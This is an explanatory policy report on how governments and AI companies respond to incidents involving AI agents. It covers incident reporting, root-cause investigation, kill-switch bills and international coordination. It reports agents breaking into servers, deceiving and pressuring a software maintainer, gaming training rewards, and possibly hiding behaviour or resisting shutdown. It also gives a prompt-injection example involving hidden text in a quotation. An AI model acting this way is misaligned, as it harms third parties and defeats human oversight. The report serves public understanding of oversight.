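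Attacks by outsiders do not count. If hidden text in a contractor's quotation gets the care home's agent to order a boiler, the agencies would treat the order as instructed, because an attacker gave the instruction. This separates attacks from cases where an agent acts without instruction. In the first hour, though, the staff may see only an unexplained boiler order, and they will have to stop the agent before they know whether an attacker caused it.

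National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance forms and lawsuits. That would give them some force without a new law.

The practices do less for the victims. Under them, developers should notify anyone whose systems their agents compromised, but a voluntary document cannot give victims a right to be told. TechRadar counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. That delay is a fact, though the TechRadar writer has an interest in the point because he sells security services to potential victims.

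People can learn from near misses without anyone being hurt. Ezell and colleagues note that aviation, healthcare and industrial operations collect extensive data on accidents and near misses, which analysts use to examine single cases and look for patterns. The notes that agents left for one another on OpenAI's server in May, two months before the break-in, would have been worth reporting under such a system.

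NIST plans to revise its main guide to handling security incidents and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### Finding out why it happened

A report can establish that an agent broke into a server without explaining why. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or review them closely.

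Investigators would first ask which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. The investigators would also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

They would then look for the cause in training. If they suspect that an agent hacks servers because training rewarded it for finding hidden answers, they could search the training data for such rewards and run the model again in similar situations. They could also do an ablation test, which means training a version without the suspect data. If that version doesn't hack servers, the explanation gains support. If it still does, a remedy based on that explanation would probably have failed.

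This requires far more access than METR had at OpenAI in August. Investigators would have to run the models themselves, see complete records and interview staff. They also need the company to have kept the evidence. The October practices call for preserving model weights and intermediate checkpoints (saved versions from earlier in training), because without them nobody can run the same model again.

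METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones for quick answers. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. After a pause that short, a company can resume training before anyone has established why its agents misbehaved.

Restarting without knowing the cause can make things worse, since penalising bad behaviour may only teach the model to hide it. The October practices therefore recommend "training-safe recovery", which means repairing a training run without reinforcing the bad behaviour or making it harder to detect. This is sensible, but researchers don't yet have a dependable way to do it.

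METR's proposal has no legal force. METR worked at OpenAI on terms the company set, whereas air accident investigators can act without an invitation from the airline.

### In an emergency

In July 2025 the research organisation RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study of how prepared governments were for a loss of control. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no shared view of the best warning signs and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. They recommended an agreed definition of loss of control, escalation procedures that developers practise regularly, protection for whistleblowers, and fast, flexible containment measures. They also warned that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

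The October practices include a definition and recommend drills, but they still set no threshold. Each company is supposed to set its own severity scores, and the agencies leave further work on common scores for later. Two companies could rate the same break-in differently, and neither rating would require a government to act.

The AI Kill Switch Act would set a threshold in law. The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order if, for example, a system:

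- sabotaged an instruction to shut down
- hid its actions or abilities from monitors
- gained unauthorised access to its own weights
- caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage through unintended conduct.

Another trigger, pursuing a goal that the developer never intended, is so broad that it could cover ordinary reward hacking, so the bill requires a proportionate response. Officials might first order a company to restrict access, reduce a model's computing power or disable one ability. The company would carry out the order, since the government would have no switch of its own. Officials could inspect the company's systems to check that it had complied. Developers might also have to move services that depend on the model to a backup, which would help an organisation like the care home.

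The bill covers companies that offer a system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if developing the system took more than $100 million worth of computing power. An unreleased model has no outside users and earns nothing, so unless the final wording dealt with this, the law might not cover the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Speed is another difficulty. The secretary would have to determine that an incident had occurred and consult two other senior officials before the developer received an order. Even if this took six hours, it would not have helped in July. The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours, and OpenAI did not know about it at the time, so officials would have had nothing to decide. The power looks more useful against a slower failure, or against a company that knows about the danger and refuses to act.

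A Senate bill from John Kennedy, a Republican, would also require a kill switch but leave its use to the companies. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for analysing prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The size limits in the Lieu and Moran bill largely avoid Paul's objection.

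Two days later Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide and to consider a kill switch for advanced systems. He had vetoed a bill with a similar requirement about two years earlier. The order does not yet require developers to build anything. The Indian Express reports that some experts would build the switch into chips, which would cover more systems but could take years of redesign.

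### Across borders

An American order would not reach a model that a foreign company runs abroad. It might not even help foreign victims of an American model, who may not know whom to call. In September the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel is useful because it lets one government warn the other, but a warning does not oblige anyone to stop a system.

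A warning is useful only if both sides have the same facts. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, proposes a short standard record that countries could share without first agreeing on the same laws. The July tests at the UK's AI Security Institute show what most of that record might look like.

| Entry | The July tests |
|---|---|
| Task and tools | A cybersecurity challenge, with internet access and some safeguards switched off |
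| Action outside the task | An agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press its maintainer |
| Containment | The institute ended the runs and isolated the machines |
| Effect on others | The maintainer refused the code, and investigators found no harm |
| Changes afterwards | More network isolation, live monitoring and a safer test design |

The record would also separate what an agent did from what researchers think it intended. Some details would have to stay confidential, since a full account of a break-in can show others how to repeat it. Smaller laboratories might struggle with the cost, and for now no country has to file such a record or read anyone else's.

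### Binding rules, promises or a slower pace

In September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump encourages "self-policing" and resists anything that might hold the industry back, because he considers the industry vital to international competition and the stock market. An accord is quicker to adopt than a law and easier to revise. But a company can also drop an accord when it is under pressure from a rival, which is when the promise would be most useful.

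Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and understand. If she is right, even an honest company's assurances about its own models will become less reliable as the stakes rise.

In an essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing frontier AI development so that safety research could catch up. He proposed giving independent auditors the same access as employees, having companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and seeking coordination with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with his call to slow down.

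If one company pauses for three months and its competitors do not, it falls three months behind, and the world may be no safer. If they all pause, none falls behind, but each has a reason to cheat. Auditors inside every company could make cheating harder, so Amodei's first proposal partly supports his second. Auditors could not do this in a country that refused to admit them.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, opposed collective action of this kind, The Indian Express reports. Nvidia sells the chips that frontier developers use, so a slowdown could reduce its sales. Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers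 pushing?* (2026). AI leaders may not expect regulation to bankrupt them, since rules that apply to everybody may cost large companies less than small ones. That is a fair reason to examine the details of what Amodei and Altman support, but it isn't evidence about whether the danger is real.

Others think slowing down is not enough. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently, and a new group called Irreplaceable is campaigning for a halt to all frontier development. Its director argues that Congress works slowly and that a halt would give it time to write good laws. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, though that doesn't mean they want a complete halt.

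None of the main federal proposals was law by 4 December.

| Proposal | What it would do | Who could order a stop | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Make large developers able to slow or shut down their models | Secretary of homeland security | Stalled in the House |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the US | The company | Blocked from a fast vote on 16 September |
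| FRONTIER Act | Require audits and risk assessments of frontier developers | Secretary of commerce, facing "imminent catastrophic risk" | One of its two lead sponsors is rewriting it |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Have NIST write guidelines for tracking and controlling agents | Nobody | Announced on 9 September |
| Superintelligence ban | Stop companies from developing or deploying it | The ban itself would apply to everyone | Proposed by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar |

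If Congress passed both the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, two departments would each have the power to halt the same model. That might be useful if one hesitated, but a company could also receive conflicting orders during an emergency.

The FRONTIER Act has prompted a dispute over who should make the rules. Its original text would bar states from imposing their own risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on frontier developers. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argues that differing state rules are especially costly for small businesses. Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of the Utah bill, thinks a proposed three-year bar on state rules would stop states from responding to new dangers. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

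Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, is revising it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one and to require more incident reporting. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Bills that have not passed by early January lapse and must be reintroduced in the new Congress. Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone is present. Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to reach that. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan laws but describes their scope and timing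 as uncertain.

States may act sooner. Democrats won full control of six more in November, and Fiefia, now a senator-elect in Utah, plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session.
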